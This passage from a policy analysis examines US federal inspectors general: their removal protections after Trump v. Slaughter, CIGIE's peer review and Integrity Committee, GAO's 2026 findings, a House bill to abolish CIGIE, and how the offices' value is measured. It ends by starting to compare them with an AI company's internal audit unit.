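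A court could uphold some parts of the rule and strike down others. Suppose that on March 1 a President decides to dismiss an inspector general who is leading a criminal investigation. Requiring the President to send Congress written reasons that day does not reduce his control of the investigation. Delaying the dismissal until March 31 does reduce it, and barring the President from putting the inspector general on leave in the meantime reduces it further. The duty to explain should therefore be the easiest part of the rule to defend, and the limit on leave the hardest.

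The Court usually strikes out an invalid removal restriction and leaves the rest of the law in force. A judge could do the same here by striking out the waiting period but keeping the requirement to give written reasons. Congress would then learn why the President had dismissed an inspector general, but the inspector general would have no time to brief committees or hand over cases. The inspectors general dismissed in 2025 would still have a complaint, because Trump sent Congress no reasons.

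### The first test of Perkins

A month after *Slaughter*, a federal trial judge in Virginia had to decide whether *Perkins* was still valid. The administration had dismissed Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, in February 2025. She belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, whose members have legal protection against arbitrary dismissal. Government lawyers argued that *Slaughter* had left exceptions only for officials who use no executive power or whose work has traditionally been done outside the executive branch. They also argued that *Perkins* had never covered officials with administrative authority like hers.

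Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected both arguments in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*. He applied the *Morrison* test, asking whether Comans's protection kept the President from performing his constitutional duty. His answer was "a clear 'no'", according to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026). He doubted that Comans was an officer at all, but he did not need to decide, because the law could protect her either way.

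Baker and his colleagues agree with the ruling. They argue that the President keeps control of inferior officers because he can now freely dismiss the principal officers above them, who can override their decisions. This argument works well for a financial officer but less well for an inspector general, whose superior may not suppress a finding. But the President can still decide what the government does about the finding, which may be the control that matters.

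Nachmanoff's decision does not bind other courts, and the question may well reach the Supreme Court. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, has taken nearly the opposite view. Its two remaining members, whom the President can dismiss, held that the board lacks jurisdiction when an agency invokes Article II to remove an inferior officer. The *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026) argues that this test would leave no inferior officer with any protection. The *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) defends such protections for immigration judges.

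The outcome matters for the offices of inspectors general even if inspectors general have no protection. When a President dismisses an inspector general, a deputy often takes over, and many deputies are career officials with protections like Comans's. If *Perkins* is overruled, the President could dismiss those deputies more easily.

### Easier to protect, but closer to the auditee

*Perkins* most clearly covers inferior officers whom a department head appoints, including many inspectors general at smaller agencies. Congress could probably require cause before the head of such an agency dismissed one, but it would have much more trouble protecting the inspector general of the Defense Department, whom the President appoints. Oddly, the inspectors general with the better legal claim to protection are therefore those appointed by the heads of the agencies they audit.

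*Slaughter* even helps the smaller offices in one respect. The Court's 2010 decision made it risky to give an inspector general for-cause protection when the inspector general's superiors also had it. If the President can now dismiss those superiors at will, the inspector general's protection is the only layer left.

For-cause protection in a smaller agency would also give the inspector general some independence from the White House. Libertarian Guide's *Limits on the President's Power to Remove Inferior Officers* recounts *Aviel v. Gor* (2025), in which two appeals court judges concluded that the President probably could not dismiss the chief executive of the Inter-American Foundation, a small development agency, even though he could dismiss the board that appointed her. But that decision came before *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of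 For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists whether the President can dismiss such officers directly as one of the questions now open.

In practice, a President may not need that power. Under the two-thirds rule for commissions, removing the FTC's inspector general normally takes four of five votes. By June 2026 the dismissals had left only two commissioners, so if the rule counts only sitting members, two votes would be enough. Congress could require a minimum number of votes, such as three, with *Perkins* as precedent. That would prevent two commissioners from removing the inspector general on their own, but a President could still fill the empty seats with allies.

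Congress could also have someone outside the audited agency appoint its inspector general. The Constitution lets Congress give the appointment of inferior officers to a court or the head of a department. The head of one department might therefore appoint the inspector general of another, with for-cause protection. This would distance the inspector general from the audited department without making the President the appointing official, but both department heads would still serve at the President's pleasure. Judges chose an investigator of the executive branch in *Morrison*, but having them choose its auditors would invite a separate constitutional challenge.

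### Protections that do not limit removal

Congress has safer options that leave the President free to dismiss an inspector general but give the President less to gain or more to lose by doing so. The simplest is to require the President to send Congress specific reasons on the day of the dismissal. A waiting period would give Congress more time but would be easier to challenge in court, as the disputes over the current rule show.

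Succession rules reduce what a President gains by dismissing an inspector general. If an experienced deputy takes over automatically, open investigations are more likely to continue. Congress could strengthen the current rule by requiring outside candidates for acting inspector general to have worked in an inspector general's office for a year instead of 90 days. This would restrict whom the President can choose as a temporary replacement but not the power of removal, and Presidents already get most of their power to choose acting officials from statutes.

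*Slaughter* also leaves Senate consent in place. Roberts wrote that senators may still decide "whether to confirm those with whom the President would prefer to work", so they can still delay confirming a successor to get an explanation for a dismissal. But extending Senate confirmation to the smaller agencies would take their inspectors general outside the clearest part of *Perkins*, because the President would then appoint them.

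Publication duties, such as the one behind the Pentagon's report on the war with Iran, apply to whoever holds the post. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could also require inspectors general to publish a list of pending reviews with planned completion dates, so that outsiders would notice if a new inspector general dropped one. The list would have to leave out criminal investigations and classified work, and a replacement could still publish a weaker report on time.

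Congress can also attach conditions to funding, as it did during the dispute over the FBI's records. It could withhold part of the budget for a Secretary's own office until the President explained a dismissal. A court might treat a very large penalty as a removal restriction, so a modest one would be safer. The condition should also apply to money the administration wants to spend, because withholding the inspector general's own budget would only weaken the office further.

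## Checking the work and conduct of inspectors general

The rules that protect inspectors general from the agencies they audit also make it harder to deal with one who does poor work or mistreats employees. Suppose an inspector general is examining a Secretary's travel expenses, and the Secretary receives a complaint that the inspector general has been bullying staff. The complaint may well be true, but if the Secretary asks the President to act on it, Congress will reasonably suspect retaliation, and the travel inquiry may stall. If the Secretary does nothing, the employees have nobody inside the agency to turn to, because the inspector general's office cannot credibly investigate its own head.

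Congress assigned inspectors general to check one another through their council, CIGIE. Their offices conduct peer reviews of the quality of each other's work, and CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles allegations of misconduct.

### CIGIE's members and leaders

The U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* makes the council (CIGIE) an independent body within the executive branch. Its members are the statutory inspectors general and six other officials, two from the Office of Management and Budget and one each from the FBI, the Office of Government Ethics, the Office of Personnel Management and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees from retaliation.

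The council's members elect an inspector general as chair for a two-year term. Cheryl Mason, the inspector general of Veterans Affairs, held the post in July 2026. The chair runs the council's staff and appoints four of the Integrity Committee's six members. OMB's deputy director for management is the "executive chairperson", who presides over meetings and authorizes the contributions that pay for much of the council's work.

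CIGIE trains staff, runs websites and recommends candidates. It also plans joint reviews of problems that involve more than one agency and mediates when two offices claim the same investigation. It sets professional standards, which members must follow where they apply. But the law leaves each inspector general's authority intact, so the council cannot tell them what to audit.

### How peer review works

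Government auditing standards call for an outside review of each audit office about every three years. CIGIE's *IG Peer Reviews* lists the schedules in three-year blocks, such as 2023 to 2025. Inspections and investigations have separate reviews. The standards depend on the kind of work:

- for audits, GAO's government auditing standards, which reviewers apply with the help of CIGIE's *Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of the Audit Organizations* (2014) and its later editions;
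- for inspections and evaluations, CIGIE's own standards;
- for investigations, CIGIE's investigative standards and, in offices with police powers, guidelines from the Attorney General.

The steps are much the same for each. CIGIE's *Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Inspection and Evaluation Organizations* includes a model agreement and three checklists, which cover most of the process:

1. The reviewing office and the office under review sign an agreement on the scope and timing.
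2. The reviewers compare the office's written policies with the standards.
3. They take a sample of finished reports and check whether the staff followed those policies, for example by keeping evidence for each finding.
4. They write a report with any recommendations, and the office under review can respond.

An audit review ends in one of three ratings. A "pass" means the office's quality controls give reasonable assurance that its audits meet the standards. "Pass with deficiencies" means the controls give that assurance except for particular problems the reviewers describe. "Fail" means the problems are serious enough to remove that assurance. In an investigative review, the reviewers decide whether the office complies with the standards.

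Each inspector general must include the results of reviews of the office in the semiannual report to Congress, along with any recommendations from earlier reviews that the office has not carried out. Some offices also post the full reviews. The Labor Department's office, for instance, put its reviews on a web page that it described as giving "an additional, external level of assurance".

Peer review checks an office's methods, not its choice of subjects. An office could pass with perfectly documented audits of travel vouchers even if it never examined the department's failing computer system, while one that uncovered a huge fraud could receive a lower rating for careless files. Reviewers would also need to judge which subjects deserved attention and whether the agency changed anything as a result, which is hard to do with a checklist. Because reviewers will face the same review themselves,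 they have expertise but may be reluctant to be harsh.

Even so, a narrow test has some value. Agencies often attack the method behind a finding they dislike, and this is harder to do when the inspector general's office has recently passed the test.

### How the Integrity Committee handles a complaint

The Integrity Committee has jurisdiction over inspectors general, the senior staff who report directly to them, others they designate, and the two top officials of the Office of Special Counsel. Its six members are four inspectors general, an FBI official, and the director of the Office of Government Ethics or a substitute. The inspectors general must include some from large departments and some from smaller bodies, and one of them chairs the committee.

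Anyone can send in a complaint. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Inspectors General* (2023) calculates that a case can take 217 days without extensions. For a complaint that arrives on January 1, 2027, the deadlines would fall as follows:

1. **By January 8,** representatives of the Justice Department, the Office of Special Counsel and the committee decide where the complaint should go. The Justice Department takes possible crimes, and the Office of Special Counsel takes matters such as retaliation against employees.
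2. **By February 7,** the committee decides whether to investigate. It can take another 30 days if it explains the delay to Congress.
3. **By July 7,** the committee's chair must complete the investigation, which has a limit of 150 days. Another OIG does the work, usually one of similar size. If the investigation runs over, the chair must notify Congress and brief the responsible committees every 30 days.
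4. **By August 6,** the committee sends its report and recommendations to Congress and to the official who can act on them. That is the President for an establishment inspector general and the agency head for a DFE inspector general.

The accused person can respond before the committee reaches its final conclusions. Since 2022, the office that investigates an establishment inspector general must also belong to an establishment. If the committee closes a complaint from a member of Congress without investigating, it must explain why to the main oversight committees within 60 days.

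The committee cannot discipline anyone, but its findings can still end a career. Laura Wertheimer, the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, resigned in 2021 after the committee substantiated allegations that Wertheimer and other senior leaders had mistreated staff. In 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission told Congress that it would put its longtime inspector general, A. Roy Lavik, on leave. The committee had found "substantial misconduct", including wrongly revealing whistleblowers' identities.

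The Lavik case shows what an outside investigation adds. A commission that sidelines its own inspector general looks suspicious, and Congress would normally have had to choose between the commission's account and Lavik's. Instead, it could read a report by people who did not work for either.

The arrangement is weaker when the complaint concerns CIGIE's chair. Employees have accused Mason of watering down findings at Veterans Affairs. If a complaint about her reached the committee, the inspectors general judging it could include people she had appointed. The law requires procedures to avoid conflicts of interest, but it does not transfer her power of appointment in such a case.

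### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), published in May, examined how the committee worked from October 2020 through March 2025. House Republicans requested the study. GAO interviewed staff, reviewed a random sample of 79 cases, and read the files of five completed investigations.

| Stage | Number | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 16,245 | 100% |
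| Cases sent for review | 460 | 2.8% |
| Investigations completed | 15 | 0.09% |

The committee thus completed about one investigation for every 1,083 complaints. This low rate alone doesn't show whether the committee was careful or negligent. The committee accepts complaints by email from anyone, including people who are angry at an agency rather than its inspector general. Other complaints belong with the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel. Some of the 15 investigations probably began with complaints made before the period, and some complaints made near the end of it could still lead to investigations.

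The committee's screening of complaints is more worrying. A single program manager decided which ones were frivolous. The committee's written standards required a lawyer to check those decisions, but its chair dropped the check in January 2021 and nobody recorded the change. GAO warned that valid complaints could go uninvestigated. It did not measure how often this happened, because it drew its sample from the cases that had passed the screening. An independent reviewer could find out by examining a few hundred of the other 15,785 complaints.

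GAO estimated that only 24% of cases met every deadline in the opening and review stages. In almost half of the cases that missed a deadline, the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel took more than seven business days to decide whether a complaint should go to the committee. In a similar share, committee members did not get a written legal analysis a week before they met, sometimes because the chair had allowed the lawyers to brief them orally.

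None of the five investigations met the 150-day limit. The shortest took 427 days and the longest 1,246, or nearly three and a half years. GAO chose the five to cover different kinds of offices and outcomes, so their average would not be reliable, but they make up a third of all investigations completed in the period. The committee also missed 10 of the 73 updates it owed Congress on these cases.

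Delay can affect the outcome of an investigation. In one case, the investigating OIG concluded that an official had lacked candor with its investigators. The committee disagreed and attributed the official's answers to the four years that had passed since the events, but it did not explain the disagreement in its final report. GAO found that the committee's conclusions differed from the investigating OIG's in four of the five cases. The official deciding on discipline would have received both sets of conclusions.

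The trouble comes partly from the committee's dependence on borrowed investigators. In 2025 it had three full-time staff, a lawyer on loan and a budget of $1.3 million. It had to find an office willing to investigate a fellow inspector general, and it had little control over that office afterward. The investigating offices failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports they owed. The committee relied on peer reviews to catch poor investigations, but it had never received notice that a reviewer had selected one of its cases.

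By contrast, the Defense Department's inspector general has a unit of trained investigators who handle cases against senior officials. A similar unit at CIGIE would cost more, but CIGIE would not have to wait for volunteers.

CIGIE agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include restoring the lawyer's check and explaining disagreements with the investigating office. In July 2026 GAO still listed all eight as open.

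### The case of Joseph Cuffari

The committee's most disputed investigation concerned Joseph Cuffari, who became inspector general of Homeland Security in 2019 after President Trump nominated him. In findings made public in October 2024, the committee concluded that Cuffari had misled senators during his confirmation about an earlier misconduct inquiry, and that he had abused his authority by paying a law firm about $1.4 million to investigate former senior colleagues with whom he had clashed. It recommended that President Biden consider discipline, up to and including removal.

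Cuffari denied wrongdoing and had sued in 2023 to stop the investigation. His defenders thought the committee was singling him out. In June 2024, the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported allegations that the committee was investigating complaints against Cuffari selectively after he issued reports critical of the Biden administration's border policies. The outlet's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs* recalls those allegations. House Republicans asked GAO for its study three months after the June article.

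The main conduct at issue dates from 2019 and 2020, before Biden took office, so the allegations cannot have begun as a reprisal for reports on his policies. But a committee can pursue true allegations selectively. This one completed only 15 investigations in four and a half years, and ruling out bias would require comparing how it treated similar complaints against other inspectors general. GAO did not make that comparison, because its study tested only whether the committee followed its procedures.

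The investigation also left both sides without an answer for years. If Cuffari had committed serious misconduct, he stayed in charge of a large office throughout. If not, he spent years defending himself while critics used the open case to discredit his reports.

Biden left Cuffari in office, and Trump kept him when he dismissed most other Cabinet inspectors general in January 2025. But in 2024 Biden moved to dismiss the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general, citing the committee's findings about his treatment of staff. A President can act on the committee's findings or ignore them, and the law requires only a report on what he did.

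### The bill to abolish CIGIE

On July 1, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent Mason a letter about GAO's findings. Its four Republican signers, including the chairman, James Comer, wrote that "systemic failures" forced them to consider every option, including taking misconduct investigations away from CIGIE. They overstated one finding by referring to "the five investigations completed" in the period, because GAO had reviewed only five of 15. But their complaint about the Integrity Committee's secrecy and delays was almost five years old, and GAO had confirmed much of it.

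The letter gave Mason until July 15 to send documents and suggest reforms. The next day, House Republicans introduced H.R. 9725, the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act. Supporters again cited GAO's report, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

A substitute text from Comer (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, sets out the plan in detail. It would abolish CIGIE one year after the bill became law and divide up some of its work:

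- OMB's director would write standards for inspections, plan joint reviews across agencies, mediate disputes between offices and run Oversight.gov.
- The government's law enforcement training centers would train staff and receive the money in CIGIE's fund.
- GAO would keep its authority over audit standards.

The bill names no successor to the Integrity Committee. The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes and the Office of Special Counsel could still handle retaliation, but no outside body would have the specific job of investigating an inspector general who abused staff or wasted money without breaking a criminal law. The bill would protect proceedings before any office it transfers, but it does not transfer the committee, so open investigations might end. This is an odd response to a report that faulted the committee for investigating too slowly and rejecting complaints without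 a second check.

Sponsors have a better argument on coordination. Providing training and running a website do not obviously require an independent agency. OMB's deputy director already presides over CIGIE's meetings, and whoever held that post also chaired the two councils that CIGIE replaced in 2008.

Setting standards and planning reviews are more sensitive. *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and other nonprofits sent on July 21, objects that OMB's director works under the President and that OMB lacks expertise in independent audits and investigations. The groups also point to OMB's shutdown of CIGIE in 2025. OMB has no inspector general of its own, and a director who disliked a series of inspections could rewrite the standards for them.

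The groups want Congress to keep the Integrity Committee and oversee efforts to fix its problems. They quote Mason's reply to GAO, in which she called it "critical that a mechanism exists" to hold inspectors general accountable. She attributed some of the committee's problems to its small staff and its structure. The committee's chair also reported that staff cuts at inspector general offices had delayed investigations. From October 2025 through March 2026, the committee received 1,508 complaints and referred 41 (2.7%) for review, almost the same share as in GAO's study.

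Fifteen former inspectors general and acting inspectors general, including three former chairs of CIGIE, also oppose the bill in POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*. Trump had dismissed several of the signers, including Phyllis Fong and Michael Missal, so those signers have reason to be wary of giving the White House more control. But the signers served under Presidents of both parties and accept that Congress could improve the current system. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* that a panel of former CIGIE leaders recommended several changes to the council in September to preserve inspectors general's independence.

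The House Oversight Committee approved the bill shortly before the August recess. By September 24 the House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

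## Judging whether inspectors general improve their agencies

An inspector general's office can pass every peer review without improving how its agency is run. Inspectors general usually argue for their value by citing the return on each dollar Congress spends on them. Their council, CIGIE, put that return at about $17 for fiscal year 2025. Most of that figure comes from amounts that auditors said agencies could save or recover, and nobody has established how much the agencies later saved.

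### The usual measures

The IG Act defines the categories for money found in audits, which CIGIE's *Toolkit for Identifying and Reporting Monetary Impact* (2024) explains. CIGIE's annual reports add the results of investigations. The main measures are:

- Questioned costs: spending that auditors object to because it appears to break a law or contract, lacks adequate documents, or was unnecessary or unreasonable.
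- Disallowed costs: the part of the questioned costs that the agency's managers agree the government should not pay.
- Funds put to better use: money the agency could use more efficiently by following a recommendation, for example by canceling a grant that nobody is drawing on.
- Investigative receivables and recoveries: fines, restitution and settlements from criminal and civil cases, plus voluntary repayments.
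- Successful prosecutions: convictions, plus agreements that let a defendant avoid trial by meeting certain conditions.
- Recommendations: how many the office makes, how many the agency accepts and how many it carries out.

The toolkit gives an example of how questioned costs shrink. Auditors question $50,000, of which $35,000 seems to violate agency policy and $15,000 has no supporting documents. The agency then finds all the missing documents and decides that $5,000 of the $35,000 complied with its policy. It disallows the remaining $30,000, which it still has to collect.

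Inspectors general used to report both questioned and disallowed costs. Since the 2022 amendments, only the agency head has to report disallowed costs. Inspectors general may still publish them, but their semiannual reports have to show only questioned costs, which are larger and less meaningful.

### The return on a dollar

According to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal year 2025, about 13,800 employees of inspector general offices issued 1,999 audits, inspections and evaluations, and their investigations contributed to 3,957 successful prosecutions. The offices identified $65.6 billion in potential savings on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion, or about $16.80 per dollar of budget, which CIGIE rounds to $17. The budget figure leaves out the intelligence agencies' offices because their budgets are classified.

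The $65.6 billion consists of $22.9 billion in funds put to better use, $22.1 billion in questioned costs and $20.6 billion in investigative receivables and recoveries. CIGIE does not say how much of the first two amounts agencies agreed to. If *a* is the share they agreed to, the return per dollar is (20.6 + 45.0*a*) / 3.9. The result depends heavily on *a*, and on how much of the investigative money the government collects:

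| What counts | Total | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All audit sums and all investigative sums | $65.6 billion | $17 |
| Half of the audit sums and all investigative sums | $43.1 billion | $11 |
| Investigative sums only | $20.6 billion | $5 |
| A tenth of the audit sums and half of the investigative sums | $14.8 billion | $4 |

The first and third rows use CIGIE's totals, while the shares in the other two are hypothetical. Even the lowest figure would exceed the offices' cost. The offices would break even if only 6% of the potential savings were real.

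The reported return is encouraging, but it does not prove that the offices pay for themselves. The total includes the results of work by people outside the offices' budgets, such as the Defense Contract Audit Agency's auditors and the other law enforcement agencies that share investigations. CIGIE acknowledges that more than one office may report the same contract audit. Agencies would also have caught some of the mistakes themselves. And Congress cannot infer from an average return what it would gain by hiring another hundred auditors, since offices presumably examine the most promising subjects first.

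The ratio also moves too much from year to year to be a good measure of performance. It was about $16 in 2019, according to CIGIE. Mark Greenblatt, then the Interior Department's inspector general, told Federal News Network that it was $26 for fiscal year 2023. It fell to $18 in 2024, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2025). It fell mainly because funds put to better use dropped from $74.6 billion to $26.4 billion.

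Few people seem to check these numbers closely. In both the 2024 and 2025 reports, the ten-year total for funds put to better use is about $21 billion too low because the 2018 entry has a decimal point in place of a comma and was added as $21 million instead of $21 billion. The reports that offices posted on Oversight.gov in 2024 identified only about $23 billion in potential savings, less than half of the $52.7 billion that CIGIE credited to audit recommendations that year. Contract audits and unpublished reports might explain the gap, but readers cannot trace most of CIGIE's figure to a public report.

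Government Executive's *Dollar Value of IGs* (2011) reported GAO's estimate that inspectors general could return $18 for every dollar invested, based on $43.3 billion in potential savings in fiscal year 2009. But GAO described its review as presenting information "as reported by the IGs", so the review did not independently test those savings.

### Why potential savings are not money saved

In fiscal year 2010, a single office accounted for more than half of the potential savings reported for federal inspectors general. USPS OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010) claimed a "total financial impact" of $70.6 billion for six months of work at the Postal Service. One of the office's proposals was to recover $75 billion that the inspector general said the Postal Service had overpaid into a federal pension fund. CIGIE's *A Progress Report to the President* (2011) reported $87.2 billion in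 potential savings for the fiscal year, including nearly $50 billion from the office's work on the pension overpayment and on electronic payments. Without that work, the total would have been about $37 billion.

CIGIE counted only audit savings "agreed to by management" that year, a stricter test than it uses now. But management's agreement was not enough to recover the pension money for the Postal Service, because Congress had to change the law. Even if Congress had done so, the money would have moved from one federal fund to another, which would have helped the Postal Service a great deal without saving the government as a whole $75 billion.

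Other large findings concern money that agencies cannot prove was spent properly. In 2025 the Agriculture Department's inspector general identified $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief program for farm and food workers. The agency running the program could not show how it had ensured that 15 grantees spent the money on authorized purposes. That is a serious failure, but the grantees may have spent much of the money properly.

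POGO has pointed out that each inspector general decides how to calculate the return, so one may count a single year of savings while another counts five. If an audit stops $10 million a year in waste, the first office reports $10 million and the second reports $50 million for the same work. CIGIE found that most offices forecast no more than three years ahead unless they could justify a longer period. CIGIE also allows offices to assign a dollar value to staff time by multiplying the hours saved by an hourly wage. Saving time is useful, but the agency's spending will not fall if it keeps the same employees.

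The return figure also leaves out much of what inspectors general accomplish, especially prevention. If a clinic owner decides not to bill Medicare for imaginary patients because investigators recently caught a competitor doing it, there is no case to open and no money to recover. An office that deters fraud well could therefore report smaller recoveries than one that only pursues money after it is stolen.

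There is sometimes evidence that an inspector general has prevented bad payments. The inspector general of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions, found that the corporation had paid aid to pension plans on behalf of thousands of dead people. The plans agreed to return more than $100 million, which is easy to count. The office then helped develop a computer model that flagged doubtful applications before payment, and four plans withdrew theirs. Stopping a bad payment is better than recovering it, but estimating the savings requires guessing how much the government would otherwise have paid.

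Some results of an inspector general's work cannot sensibly be measured in dollars. The inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation investigated harassment at the agency and reported on the conduct of five senior officials, none of whom still works there.

### Compliance and performance

A compliance audit checks whether people followed the rules, while a performance audit checks whether a program achieves its purpose. In 2018 the Labor Department's inspector general audited the performance of Job Corps, which provides education and job training to low-income people aged 16 to 24. The auditors examined whether trainees found suitable work, whereas a compliance audit might have checked whether contractors billed correctly and kept the required records. The auditors concluded that Job Corps could not show how much its training had helped people get meaningful jobs that matched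 the training.

That finding is more useful to Congress than a list of faulty invoices, but it does not show whether Job Corps works. A trainee who returned to an old job might otherwise have been unemployed. To measure the program's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) compared applicants from the mid-1990s who were admitted by lottery with those who were turned away, about 15,400 people in all. Those admitted earned more a few years later, but tax records showed that the gain lasted only for the older ones. An inspector general can ask whether an agency has evidence of this kind, but can rarely produce it within an ordinary audit.

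Critics such as Paul Light say that the official measures push offices toward compliance work. The law requires an inspector general to list the questioned costs and funds put to better use for each report, but not outcomes such as how many trainees found good jobs. An office that spends a year reviewing travel vouchers can be fairly sure of finding some money to question, while a year spent reviewing a training program might produce an important conclusion but no dollar figure.

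Counting faults can also make the audited officials worse at their jobs. *Distortion by Audit*, by Maria Paula Gerardino, Stephan Litschig and Dina Pomeranz, examines public purchasing in Chile. The national audit office used a scoring rule to help choose which public bodies to audit, so the study could compare those just above and just below the cutoff. After being audited, public bodies held fewer auctions and bought more directly from chosen suppliers. Auctions are meant to encourage competition, but they have more rules and therefore more steps that an auditor can fault. The result comes from one country's audit rules, but any office that measures success by violations found could create the same incentive.

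In a chapter on federal oversight, Metzenbaum argues that when auditors find a poorly run program, the right response is often to help rather than punish. Counting faults encourages managers to hide their difficulties from the people who could help.

Defenders of compliance work reply that its findings are easier to verify. Investigators can check whether a contractor delivered the goods, and an agency head cannot dismiss a missing delivery as a difference of opinion. Prosecutors also need proof that someone broke a specific law, which a study of whether foreign aid works would not provide. In 2025, four men, including a USAID contracting officer, pleaded guilty in a decade-long bribery scheme involving contracts worth more than $550 million, after an investigation by USAID's inspector general, the FBI and the tax authorities.

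A compliance finding can also explain poor performance. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration identified about $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent refund checks and traced the problem to IRS employees who had not followed the procedures for verifying callers' identities, which let thieves collect other people's money. An office needs both compliance work and broader reviews of performance, though the critics are right that dollar totals favor compliance work. The Congressional Research Service expects Congress to order more reviews of how well programs perform and of complex technical programs.

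### Tests of cause and effect

To show that inspectors general improve agencies, researchers have to compare agencies that have effective inspectors general with agencies that don't. There is little evidence of this kind in the United States. Most research relies on interviews, surveys and statistics from the inspectors' own offices, and much of it examines those offices rather than the agencies. *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* (2019), by Robin Kempf and Jessica Cabrera, for example, examines how independent the offices are in practice rather than on paper. Independence makes an honest report more likely, but an agency can ignore the report. Even if independence and good management were strongly linked, it would be unclear which caused the other, because well-run agencies may tolerate independent auditors more easily.

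Several events could serve as natural experiments, in which circumstances create a comparison that researchers did not arrange. Each has a serious flaw:

- **Vacancies.** Researchers could compare an agency's performance under permanent and acting inspectors general, which GAO's 2018 survey did not do. But a President may be slowest to fill the post at an agency with something to hide, so the vacancy and the poor management could have the same cause.
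- **New offices.** Congress gave inspectors general to many smaller bodies in 1988, and researchers could compare them with similar bodies that did not get one. But Congress did not choose them at random, and a new office will uncover more fraud at first even if the true amount is falling.
- **Removals.** President Trump dismissed most Cabinet inspectors general at once in January 2025. But the administration was also cutting agencies' staff and changing their policies, so researchers could not easily separate the effect of the dismissals.

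The best evidence on auditing comes from other countries, where researchers have used random selection. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then estimated what each road had actually cost to build. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This is strong evidence that audits can prevent theft, but a village road is much easier to check than a federal department.

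Brazil's federal government used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. The lottery makes the comparison fair, but the study measured corruption from the auditors' own reports, so some officials may have just learned to hide it better.

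An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closest to the conflict of interest that the IG Act addresses. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does show that reducing an auditee's control over its auditor can change the auditee's behavior as well as the auditor's reports.

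None of these studies tested the value of reporting to a legislature as well as to an agency head. The inspector general of Veterans Affairs could run such a test, because the department has well over a hundred hospitals that do similar work:

1. The office draws lots to decide the order of its routine hospital inspections over two years, and continues to investigate urgent complaints separately.
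2. It publishes every report and sends it to Congress as the law requires. For a random half of the hospitals, it also offers a briefing to the members of Congress whose constituents use them.
3. A year after each inspection, a second team that does not know which hospitals were in which group checks whether managers have carried out the recommendations. It calculates waiting times from the original appointment records, since staff have falsified the summary figures before.

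Comparing hospitals inspected early with those still waiting would show what inspections achieve, and comparing the two briefing groups would show whether extra attention from Congress speeds up repairs. Managers might fix problems before their turn, which would make inspections look less effective than they are. The study also could not show whether an inspector general restrains a Secretary, because there is only one Secretary. But it would cost little beyond the inspections themselves and would provide better evidence on dual reporting than another survey.

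### Judging one office

GAO or a congressional committee could judge a single office without waiting for such a study. It should look at about five years of work, so that one huge finding or a temporary shortage of staff does not decide the result, and answer six questions:

1. **Does the office examine what matters?** Compare its reviews with its own list of the agency's management challenges, and count how many concerned the agency's leaders.
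2. **How much money came back?** Add up the disallowed costs that the agency collected, the investigative money that the government received and the spending that the agency actually cut or redirected. Show the largest finding separately.
3. **Did the repairs work?** Draw a random sample of 30 recommendations that the office has closed, and test whether the original problem is gone.
4. **Did programs improve?** Choose several performance audits and compare the programs' results before and after with those of similar programs that nobody audited.
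5. **How quickly did people learn of serious problems?** Measure the time from discovery to the first warning to the agency, and then to Congress.
6. **Were the findings right?** Check how many the office had to withdraw or correct, and how its criminal cases ended.

The share of recommendations that an agency accepts is a poor answer to the third question. The Postal Service accepted 141 of its inspector general's 149 significant recommendations in the half-year that produced the $70.6 billion figure, according to USPS OIG. A high rate may only mean that the office asked for easy changes. An agency can also accept a recommendation without carrying it out. OMB's revised instructions tell agencies to confirm with the inspector general that they have completed a promised action, but an agency that promised a new policy manual can meet that requirement by issuing one, even if employees never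 read it.

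## Giving an AI company's audit unit an outside reporting line

Most large companies already have an internal audit unit, which resembles an inspector general's office. It checks whether the company's controls work, and its staff do not run the operations they examine. The head of the unit, often called the chief audit executive, normally reports to the board of directors on the audit plan, the findings, and the head's own appointment and dismissal. The head reports to the chief executive on administrative matters such as payroll and expenses. Auditors also call this dual reporting, but the board and the chief executive are both inside the company.

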